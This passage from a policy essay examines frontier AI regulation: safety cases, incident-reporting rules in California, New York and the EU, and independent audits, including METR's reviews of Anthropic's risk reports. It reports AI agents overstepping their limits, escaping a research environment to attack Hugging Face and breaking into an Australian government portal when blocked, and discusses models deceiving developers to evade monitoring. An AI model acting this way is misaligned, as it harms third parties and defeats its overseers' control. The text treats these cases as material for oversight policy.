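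A rule with an expiry date lapses unless the legislature renews it, so somebody has to defend it again in light of experience. But a useful rule may lapse because of an unrelated dispute. In the United States, a 2015 law that protected companies when they shared information about cyberattacks expired in September 2025 and stayed out of force for about six weeks during a government shutdown. By contrast, the Commission's delegated powers under the AI Act last five years and then renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. For frontier AI, it would be safer to put expiry dates on particular tests than on the duty to test. If legislators then failed to act, an outdated method would lapse, but developers would still have to test their models.

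**Broad goals.** A law can also set a goal that rarely needs changing, such as keeping the risk of a catastrophe acceptably low. It can then require each developer to prove that it meets the goal, usually with a safety case.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain formally introduced the method for nuclear power in 1965, and industries from cars to healthcare have since adopted it.

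For bioweapon risk, a developer might start by claiming that releasing its model would not significantly help anyone make such a weapon. It could argue that the model adds little to what people can already find, and that safeguards block most of the help the model could give. The trial with novices would support the first argument, and a record of failed attacks on the safeguards would support the second. A reviewer can then challenge each step in this reasoning. For instance, a trial with novices does not measure how much the model would help a trained biologist.

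If developers must argue that a model is safe before releasing it, the law need not change when the technology does. If an old test is no longer adequate for a new model, the developer has to find a better one, because its safety argument no longer works. The developer also carries the burden of proof, so uncertainty about whether the model is safe counts against releasing it.

Feakins and colleagues support safety cases but think the AI field uses the term without adopting enough of the method. They point out that aviation engineers judge an aircraft safe because of decisions made throughout its design, not because it didn't crash in tests. Many proposed AI safety cases start when the model is finished and argue that it is safe because testers found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues want the argument to begin before training, with choices such as which data to leave out. This is good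 advice, but its value is limited because developers understand much less about how their choices shape a model than aircraft engineers do about a wing. AI safety cases will therefore have to rely more on testing, which makes weak tests more dangerous.

A safety case can also turn into what engineers call "paper safety", a document written to confirm what everyone already believes. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. A frontier developer racing its competitors has an even stronger motive to conclude that its system is safe. Feakins and colleagues summarise a similar criticism from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thinks safety cases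 harm clear thinking and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence.

### Flexibility and predictability

Fixed tests let a developer know what its finished model will face before it spends a billion dollars on a training run. They also treat rivals alike, which matters in a race. But they encourage developers to train for the test, and they may miss the most important danger by the time the model is ready. Broad goals are harder to train for and can cover new dangers, but they leave developers less sure what will be required and whether rivals will be treated the same way. The code of practice leans towards flexibility, repeatedly requiring "state-of-the-art" methods. What counts as state of the art changes as methods improve, but two companies can honestly disagree about what it includes.

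Legislators can reduce the conflict between keeping standards predictable and keeping them up to date by setting the procedure for updates in law and leaving the content open to change. The law might name the risks, require developers to submit a safety case for each, and have a public body publish a minimum set of tests every six months, with notice before each change. Developers would then know when the tests could change and who would change them. The public body could also have an emergency power to change the tests sooner in response to an urgent danger, if it had to explain each use and the change expired after a few months. The minimum tests would limit the advantage a developer could gain over its rivals by submitting a weaker safety case.

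### Who can afford to take part

Writing and updating standards takes staff time. According to Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's public site on standards, the European AI committee has published 18 documents and has 35 in preparation. A large technology company can pay an engineer to follow this work for years, but few charities or small firms can.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the committee. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations. The Commission had already told the group that it held no documents showing them, so outsiders can't easily check the complaint. CEN and CENELEC reply that the committee has the widest participation in the history of European AI standards. Both sides could be right, because many groups can take part while a few do most of the drafting.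 One consumer organisation, ANEC, worked on the quality management standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). But the emergency drafting group consisted of experts who were already active, which favoured those who had been able to afford to take part.

Public money helps a little. The EU-funded programme StandICT has given over €7 million to more than 900 experts on digital standards of all kinds. That averages roughly €7,800 each, which is enough for travel and some time but far less than a salary.

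Excluding the big companies would deprive the committee of their expertise, so governments need enough experts of their own to recognise a self-serving proposal. The Commission had seven officials registered as observers on the committee when it answered the Ombudsman, and about a dozen reviewed all the drafts in early 2025. The people who wrote the code's safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. It had 38 in July 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). They also warned that urgent deadlines left nobody at the Office responsible for following frontier AI and working out what new developments meant for its work. Without such people, the Office has to rely on developers to report that a test has stopped working, and a developer whose model passes the old test has little reason to do so.

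## Requiring disclosure and incident reports

Most of what a regulator needs to know about a frontier model is on the developer's computers. If the developer doesn't disclose it, the regulator may first learn of a danger from a victim. The regulator's lack of information also protects companies that are racing their competitors to develop AI.

A regulator needs to learn of a training run early enough to prepare its own tests. It needs the developer's test results before release, while the developer can still make changes. It also needs regular reports on how the developer uses the model internally, and it needs to hear about a serious accident within hours or days.

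The regulator learns from registration which models and developers exist, even when nothing has gone wrong. A published safety framework lets customers, researchers and rivals compare a company's promises with its conduct, but the company will leave out anything that would help an attacker or a competitor. A confidential summary can include those details, but outsiders can't check it. Incident reports describe what happened, and whistleblower channels let people report information that the company would rather withhold.

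### What California's law requires

SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, follows the "trust but verify" approach of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert report for the governor. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain that the state trusts developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies check what the developers say. One aim is to give legislators better evidence for later laws.

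The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) creates four main reporting duties:

- **Release reports.** Every frontier developer publishes a report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, covering basics such as its intended uses and any restrictions. Large frontier developers add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved.
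- **Safety frameworks.** Large frontier developers publish a framework, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change within 30 days with a justification.
- **Internal use.** Large frontier developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They do so every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose.
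- **Incidents.** Every frontier developer reports a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

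Developers can publish the release report on the day of release, so the state may see the test results too late to ask for changes. They don't have to tell the state when they are training a model, and a model they never release may appear only in the internal-use summaries. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, the law also sets no particular standards for the disclosures. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must depend on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

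Publishing a developer's framework at least lets outsiders check whether the developer follows it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its published framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

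Incident reports are confidential and exempt from public records requests. The Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised summary every year starting 1 January 2027, so there is no official count yet of the reports California received in the law's first year.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires the same frameworks and release reports as SB 53 and uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. It gives developers less time than SB 53 does to report incidents. It also comes closer to requiring registration. Large frontier developers must file a statement identifying themselves and their owners before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise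 Act*.

| What the authorities learn | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is building a frontier model | No notice required | Company's identity and owners, in advance | Notice within two weeks of a model reaching the compute threshold, or of the developer knowing it will |
| Test results | Public summary, by release | Public summary, by release | Detailed report to the AI Office before release, under the code of practice |
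| Internal use | Confidential summaries, normally every three months | Similar confidential summaries | No separate summary |
| Incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |

New York's statement identifies the company but includes little about the model. The EU's notice is more useful because it can arrive before training ends, but both fall far short of the registry Hadfield proposes.

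The EU's code of practice sets different reporting deadlines for different harms. A signatory has two days to report that its model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It then sends updates and a final report. This makes more sense than a single deadline, because helping a hospital under attack is more urgent than giving legislators statistics.

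In New York, when the reporting period starts may matter as much as how long it lasts. According to the governor's memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after determining that one has occurred. A developer that takes a month to decide whether an event qualifies could then report on day 33 and still meet the deadline.

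### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 9 and 13 July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) got out of a research environment and attacked Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to a hacking test. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July and reported that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI announced its part on 21 July. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI maintains that it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, but alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed warning signs for weeks.

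Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state found the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. The statute recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control count only if they cause death or injury. A catastrophe counts if it has actually caused harm, and none of these happened.

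The remaining kind of reportable incident is a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The law excludes evaluations designed to elicit this sort of deception. OpenAI was instead testing whether agents could exploit software flaws, although KQED, a public broadcaster, reported that the law expressly excludes that kind of evaluation too. It is harder to say whether the agents deceived OpenAI or merely got past its defences. If merely getting past defences doesn't count as deception, agents can break out and attack another company without creating any duty to report.

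Europe's rules fit the attack better but may not cover the model. OpenAI signed the code of practice, and the attack resembles the cybersecurity breaches that the code gives signatories five days to report. But OpenAI attributed the attack mainly to an internal research model, and the AI Act's definition excludes prototypes not yet on the market.

### The Medicare breach

On 19 June, Australian time, another internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. When websites blocked its requests for data, it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

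Documents released to the Australian parliament, set out by date in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), show three delays. After a review of billions of training and test runs, OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened. The company emailed Services Australia 29 days later, on 10 September. The Prime Minister's office learned of the incident nine days after that, and the public learned of it on 24 September.

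OpenAI had meanwhile published a framework for disclosing such incidents on 16 September, along with six reports, none of which mentioned Medicare. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* suggests that the omission was deliberate, since the framework puts cases affecting third parties on a "Slow Track". A company has good reason to wait before publishing a flaw that the victim hasn't fixed, but that doesn't justify waiting to tell the victim.

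California's 15-day rule would not have required a report, because nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. The table shows when reports would have been due if both incidents had qualified. The deadlines run from the latest date by which OpenAI must have known of each incident, assuming that the company recognised it as reportable that day.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|
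| OpenAI knew by | 21 July | 12 August |
| New York's 72 hours | 24 July | 15 August |
| EU code's 5 days for a cybersecurity breach | 26 July | 17 August |
| California's 15 days | 5 August | 27 August |
| What OpenAI did | Announced it on 21 July | Emailed the agency on 10 September |

Even California's slow 15-day deadline would have produced a report two weeks before OpenAI wrote to Australia, but the report would have gone to California officials. SB 53 lets them pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, and doesn't mention foreign governments. The 15-day rule also doesn't require a developer to warn the owner of the system its model broke into. A separate duty to tell the owner within perhaps three days would have helped Services Australia more than any report to a regulator.

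### Widening the definition without drowning the regulator

According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the original act defined incidents more broadly, to include events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, such as a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested. It also started the 72 hours once the developer had facts supporting a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. Both July's attack and the Medicare breach would have had a good chance of qualifying. On 27 March 2026, less than three months before the Medicare breach, New York's governor signed an amendment that replaced this definition with California's narrower list (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

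The broad wording would also cover an agent that deletes the wrong file, since no user requested that, and a developer running billions of tests could send an office more such reports than it can handle. OpenAI has since suggested a middle course. It wants SB 53 to require developers to monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That describes both incidents well, but it might miss an agent that takes over a website without reading anything confidential. Mission Local notes that Reuters has tied OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May.

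The proposal is right about monitoring, because a reporting deadline that starts at discovery gives developers a reason not to look for incidents. Such a deadline also would not have shortened the 54 days that passed before OpenAI documented the Medicare breach. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

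### Employees who know more than the regulator

SB 53 bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act's disclosure rules. An employee who sues only has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must run an internal channel for anonymous reports, give employees who use it monthly updates, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

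These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group. An engineer who comes across a problem while doing other work has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking but may not help if the dangerous conduct is legal.

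If a member of OpenAI's security team had warned the Australian government in August, SB 53 would not have protected them. It covers disclosures only to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. A report to the Attorney General would have qualified only if the employee had reasonable cause to believe that what looked like a minor break-in involved a catastrophic danger or a violation. New York's Act adds no whistleblower protection. The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, and it protects contractors and job applicants as well as employees.

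### When reporting looks like confessing

California sued OpenAI on 16 November under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. By then the company had publicly reported 27 such incidents, and the larger number came out only through an investigation. That number is not a count of successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. In Australia, the prime minister said an inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026).

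OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found, so other developers could conclude that being open about such problems is dangerous. Or they could conclude that secrecy is dangerous, because the state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and stonewalling investigators.

Whether a company reports an incident depends on what it expects reporting and hiding to cost. Suppose reporting would cost $5 million in legal trouble and lost business, while hiding the incident would have a 20% chance of discovery and cost $20 million if discovered. The expected cost of hiding is then $4 million, so the company has a financial reason to stay quiet. If legal protection cut the cost of reporting to $3 million, or better monitoring raised the chance of discovery to 30%, reporting would be cheaper.

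Aviation offers a model for protecting people who report incidents. Since 1976 American pilots have reported unsafe events to NASA, which can't punish them and removes their names. The aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents. Anonymity would work less well for AI, because there are so few frontier developers that a description of an incident often identifies the company.

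A better rule for AI would limit how officials may use a report. The state could agree not to use the report itself as evidence against the developer but still build a case from other evidence. The protection should lapse if the report is late or false, and it shouldn't stop victims from suing or officials from acting on a continuing danger. SB 53 keeps incident reports from the public but doesn't limit their use against the company that sent them.

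### Reports nobody can use

OpenAI's email to Services Australia arrived at 2:42 on a Thursday morning, in an inbox meant for security tips from the public. A faster report would have gone to the same inbox, which staff checked once a day and which often received hoaxes. Staff found OpenAI's message almost 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The government was not confident that it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed officials on 22 September.

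California's incident form could cause officials similar trouble. The law requires the form to include the date, a short and plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. It doesn't require developers to supply the agent's logs or say how long they took to notice the incident. Singer and colleagues say that how to sort incident information is one of the design choices California has to make early, and they want the state to make sure it gets enough detail about serious cases.

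A short first notice makes sense when a developer has only hours to write it. The developer can send a fuller account within weeks, in a common format, to an office whose staff can interpret the logs. Developers could report less serious escapes in the quarterly summaries, which would show patterns without requiring an urgent notice for each escape.

Regulators need context to interpret even good incident reports. If company A reports 80 escapes in a billion agent runs and company B reports 10 in 50 million, A has reported more escapes, but B has the higher rate, at 0.2 per million runs against 0.08. If B then reports only two, it may have made its agents safer or it may have stopped looking, and the regulator can't tell which from B's reports alone.

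## Having developers' claims checked independently

An outsider with access to company B's logs could tell whether its agents had become safer or its staff had stopped looking for problems. Frontier developers already give some outsiders access, and the White House Accord promises more such access. How much outsiders can learn depends on which of three jobs they are doing.

An evaluator tests what a model can do, such as whether it can help a novice plan laboratory work. An auditor checks whether the company followed its own rules, for instance by running that test before release and limiting who could copy the weights. A reviewer judges whether the company's evidence as a whole supports its claim that the risk is low. A company can pass an audit of its procedures even if its test is worthless, because the auditor only confirms that somebody ran it.

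Each job calls for different arrangements:

| | Testing a model | Checking procedures | Judging the safety argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access the checker needs | The model with and without its safeguards, and plenty of computing power | Records, logs and private interviews with staff | All of these, plus internal research and unreleased models |
| Who could do it without the developer choosing and paying them | A public institute funded by taxes | An auditor whom a regulator assigns and pays from a levy on developers | Either of these, or a charity that takes no money from developers |
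| What the checker could publish | Scores, without details that would help an attacker | Each rule the company broke | The conclusion and reasoning, with a note of what the company withheld |
| How an accrediting body could judge competence | Give candidates a model with known dangerous abilities and see who finds them | Ordinary audit qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules | Past reviews, since nobody has an answer key |

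Developers mostly choose their own checkers, decide what to show them and negotiate over what the checkers may publish. Nobody needs a licence to evaluate a frontier model. The EU's code of practice normally calls for outside testing of models with systemic risk, but a developer can skip it if it has searched early and found no qualified evaluator, or if the model is much like one already shown to be safe.

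A checker who wants to be hired again has an incentive to please the developer. The best evidence of how much this incentive can matter comes from factories in western India.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, under rules that looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to audit.

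Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the state's pollution regulator. It covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.
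- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. These were the back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

To find out how honest the old system was, the researchers also sent engineers to plants that still used it. Auditors there had reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution, but the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors' readings put 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, while the engineers' readings put only 19% there. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant as compliant.

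Under the new system that share fell by 23 percentage points, to about 5%. The plants' average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, made most of the reductions. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year, and comparing each firm's reports across the two systems showed that the same firms reported more honestly under the new incentives.

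The reform didn't end false reporting. Auditors under the new system still put 39% of plants in the band just below the particulate limit, while the back-checks put only 14% there. The experiment also can't show which change had the largest effect, because the researchers introduced them as a package. They argue that the parts depend on each other. Higher pay alone leaves room for bribes. Back-checks are weak if plants still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still wins business. Random assignment fails if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

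### How much of this applies to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in other sectors. But AI evaluation has the same conflict of interest, since a developer that chooses its evaluator can also drop one that embarrasses it. Paying evaluators centrally would be easy to copy because frontier developers are few and rich. A public body could collect a levy from them and hire the evaluators itself.

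Random assignment would work less well for frontier AI than it did in Gujarat, because only a handful of organisations can judge the safety of a frontier developer, whereas Gujarat had dozens of audit firms. A lottery among four organisations would still stop developers from choosing a lenient evaluator, but each evaluator would keep assessing the same few companies, and its employees might hope to work for one of them some day.

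Back-checks need a measurement that two honest people can both make. The engineers in Gujarat used the same technology as the auditors and sampled at the same places. A second team can likewise rerun a fifth of an evaluator's tests on a saved copy of the model, or pick past releases at random and check that the company did the tests its framework required. A judgement about a whole safety argument is much harder to back-check. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify. Cotra therefore worries that people are talking about "auditing" before the science can support it. Two reviewers who disagree about such a risk may both be honest, so paying them to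 agree would reward conformity.

Honest reports also changed what the plants did because the regulator had a record of punishing plants. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants that filed audits. An honest but damning report on a frontier model will do less if only journalists respond to it.

### What METR could and could not establish

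METR is the outside evaluator with the deepest access to frontier developers. It runs on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but developers give it access to their models and tokens to run them, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic also offered a job to a co-author of one METR report while the work was under way, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The co-author declined, and METR's updated rules would now require someone in that position to step aside. No METR employee held equity in Anthropic at the time, but the organisation has acknowledged that some staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies.

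METR takes no fees, so it avoids the most obvious problem in Gujarat, where the audited firms paid their auditors. It still depends on companies for access, and no US law requires them to keep granting it. Anthropic has compared outside evaluators to bank examiners, but bank examiners have legal powers, and a bank can't turn away an examiner it dislikes.

A careful outsider can do useful work on these terms, as METR's reviews show. In May METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about models that automate AI research. It agreed with the company's conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it. Such findings are useful because a company that is right about one model's risk by luck may be wrong about the next model.

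Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out its argument about misalignment as eight numbered claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal. Another is that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Separate claims cover how far the company's safeguards would limit the harm if such misalignment had gone unnoticed. This format lets a reviewer challenge particular steps in the argument. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, although a model's judgement of whether it is itself misaligned is weak evidence.

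METR published its outside review of this case on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

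The review was also fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge whether the conclusions followed from the evidence but not whether the evidence was accurate or complete. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic was checking the review. Still, readers of a favourable review published on such terms can't know whether the company has suppressed an unfavourable one.

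Even reviewers with much closer access may be unable to publish the evidence behind their conclusions. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They concluded that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely thanks to AI. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. METR was free to disclose the redactions and to describe in general terms what was missing.

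Anthropic's reason for redacting the evidence was that it could help other developers go faster. That is a fair point, since a detailed account of how one company doubled its speed would be very useful to its rivals. But the public then has to take METR's word for the finding. Mother Jones notes that a few days later OpenAI published research on its own models with richer data and a much more modest conclusion. Outsiders can examine OpenAI's figures more closely, but OpenAI chose which figures to release. A public body with a duty of confidentiality could reduce this problem by reading the redacted evidence and stating whether it supports the evaluator's conclusion.

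METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the study, agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but said they had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold. Anthropic set that threshold itself, and the August report lists a change to it since the previous report. An outside reviewer can dispute whether a model has crossed a threshold, but this doesn't prevent the company from changing the threshold.

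### Better terms, at the company's discretion

In October Anthropic offered evaluators firmer rights, as part of its call for a slower pace of development. It says in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, although customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three levels of access:

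| Access | What the evaluator sees | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | What it needs for one limited investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Wider | More internal information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can publicly challenge the redactions |
| Employee-like | Roughly what the company's risk assessors see | Similar to wider access |

METR has employee-like access, but SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, has only narrow access. So Anthropic can still prevent SecureBio from publishing its findings on one of the most serious risks, though the company says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards.

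These terms improve on the veto that Anthropic held over the October review. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish. METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The new terms will have changed little if METR's next reports again omit most of their best evidence.

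METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the danger from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during the same month, which separate agreements with each company can't easily do. Except where the report noted otherwise, no company had redacted anything important to its conclusions. An evaluator who examines all the rivals together can tell each of them something about whether the others are being careful. In a stag hunt, a company needs that information before it can safely slow down. But the four companies took part voluntarily, and the least careful developer has the most reason to stay out.

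### Government testers

A public institute doesn't lose income when it annoys a developer. Britain's AI Security Institute and America's CAISI also have access to government experts on weapons and hacking, which few charities can match. In November 2024 the British institute and CAISI's predecessor reported that in joint tests they could get round the safeguards of a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in most cases. In 2025 CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that together could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within a business day.

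These tests examine models and are good at finding particular flaws, which developers have every reason to want to know about before criminals do. But they can't show that no flaws remain. The US government had reportedly tested Fable 5 before Amazon's researchers found their jailbreak. Neither institute routinely checks whether a company follows its own procedures, and neither makes the final decision on whether its safety argument holds.

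The institutes also depend on developers to hand over their models. Anthropic chose not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the British institute, which had no legal power to require it. A developer may skip a test because a model is only a small update, because it is in a hurry, or because it expects a bad result, and under a voluntary system it doesn't have to give its reason. Customers can't conclude much from a published test if they don't know which models the developer withheld.

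California requires only disclosure, but Illinois will legally require outside audits from 2028 under SB 315. This will cover companies that would never have volunteered. Gujarat also required audits, and a plant that didn't file one risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. Plants bought audits to comply, but many of those audits were false. The Illinois requirement will achieve much more if auditors don't rely on the developer for their next contract and if somebody repeats a sample of their work. The state could arrange both before 2028.

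### Private regulators

Some reformers want private bodies to regulate developers as well as check their claims. In the regulatory market that Hadfield and Jack Clark propose, the government would choose the outcome it wants and license private regulators to achieve it. Each developer would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, and the government could withdraw the licence of any that failed. Hadfield and Clark hope that competition will draw money and talent into inventing better ways of regulating, which few public agencies can afford to do.

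*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which private bodies authorised by the government would certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. In return, the law would protect those developers from tort claims over what customers do with their models. If a criminal used a certified developer's model to attack a hospital, the hospital could not recover its losses from the developer through a tort claim. Civil rights and consumer protection laws would still apply. Ball wants several bodies to compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking compliance, in the belief that nobody yet knows which approach is best and that a central regulator would adapt too slowly.

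| | Regulatory market | Certified private oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | Yes | No |
| What does a developer gain? | Permission to operate | Protection from some lawsuits |
| Who writes the detailed rules? | Private regulators, to meet the government's outcome | Private bodies, to meet a heightened standard of care |
| Who can punish a lax overseer? | The government | The government |

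Both proposals let developers choose their overseer, the feature that corrupted the Gujarat system. Suppose a strict overseer's requirements cost a developer $30 million a year in tests and delays, and a lenient one's cost $5 million. Either gives legal protection worth $50 million. The developer saves $25 million by choosing the lenient overseer, and the strict one loses business until it relaxes its rules.

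Frontier AI could be more prone to this than pollution auditing, because the overseers would have few clients. If four overseers split eight developers equally, each would have two clients and would lose half its income if one left. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two credit-rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

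Supporters of both schemes rely on the government to police the overseers. In the example, suppose that the government catches a lenient overseer with probability *p*, and that the overseer's clients then lose their $50 million protection. Leniency costs a developer an expected 5 + 50*p* million dollars, against 30 million for strictness, so the threat could make strictness cheaper, but only if the government caught lenient overseers more than half the time. Gujarat's regulator also had the power to disqualify dishonest auditors, but it had so little faith in the audits that it barely read them.

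Holding private regulators accountable for outcomes works best when the outcomes are frequent enough to count, as with fraud or leaks of personal data. It works poorly for catastrophes, which are rare. Suppose strict oversight keeps the chance of a disaster at 0.1% a year, and lax oversight lets it rise to 1%. After five years, a strict regulator has a 99.5% chance of a clean record, and a lax one still has a 95% chance. The government would have to judge regulators by earlier signs, such as test results and how often agents escape, and it would need its own experts to interpret them. The confidential registry that Hadfield proposes would help, because officials could see every developer's test results and compare one private regulator's clients with another's. She wants the registry's staff to build the expertise that government now lacks.

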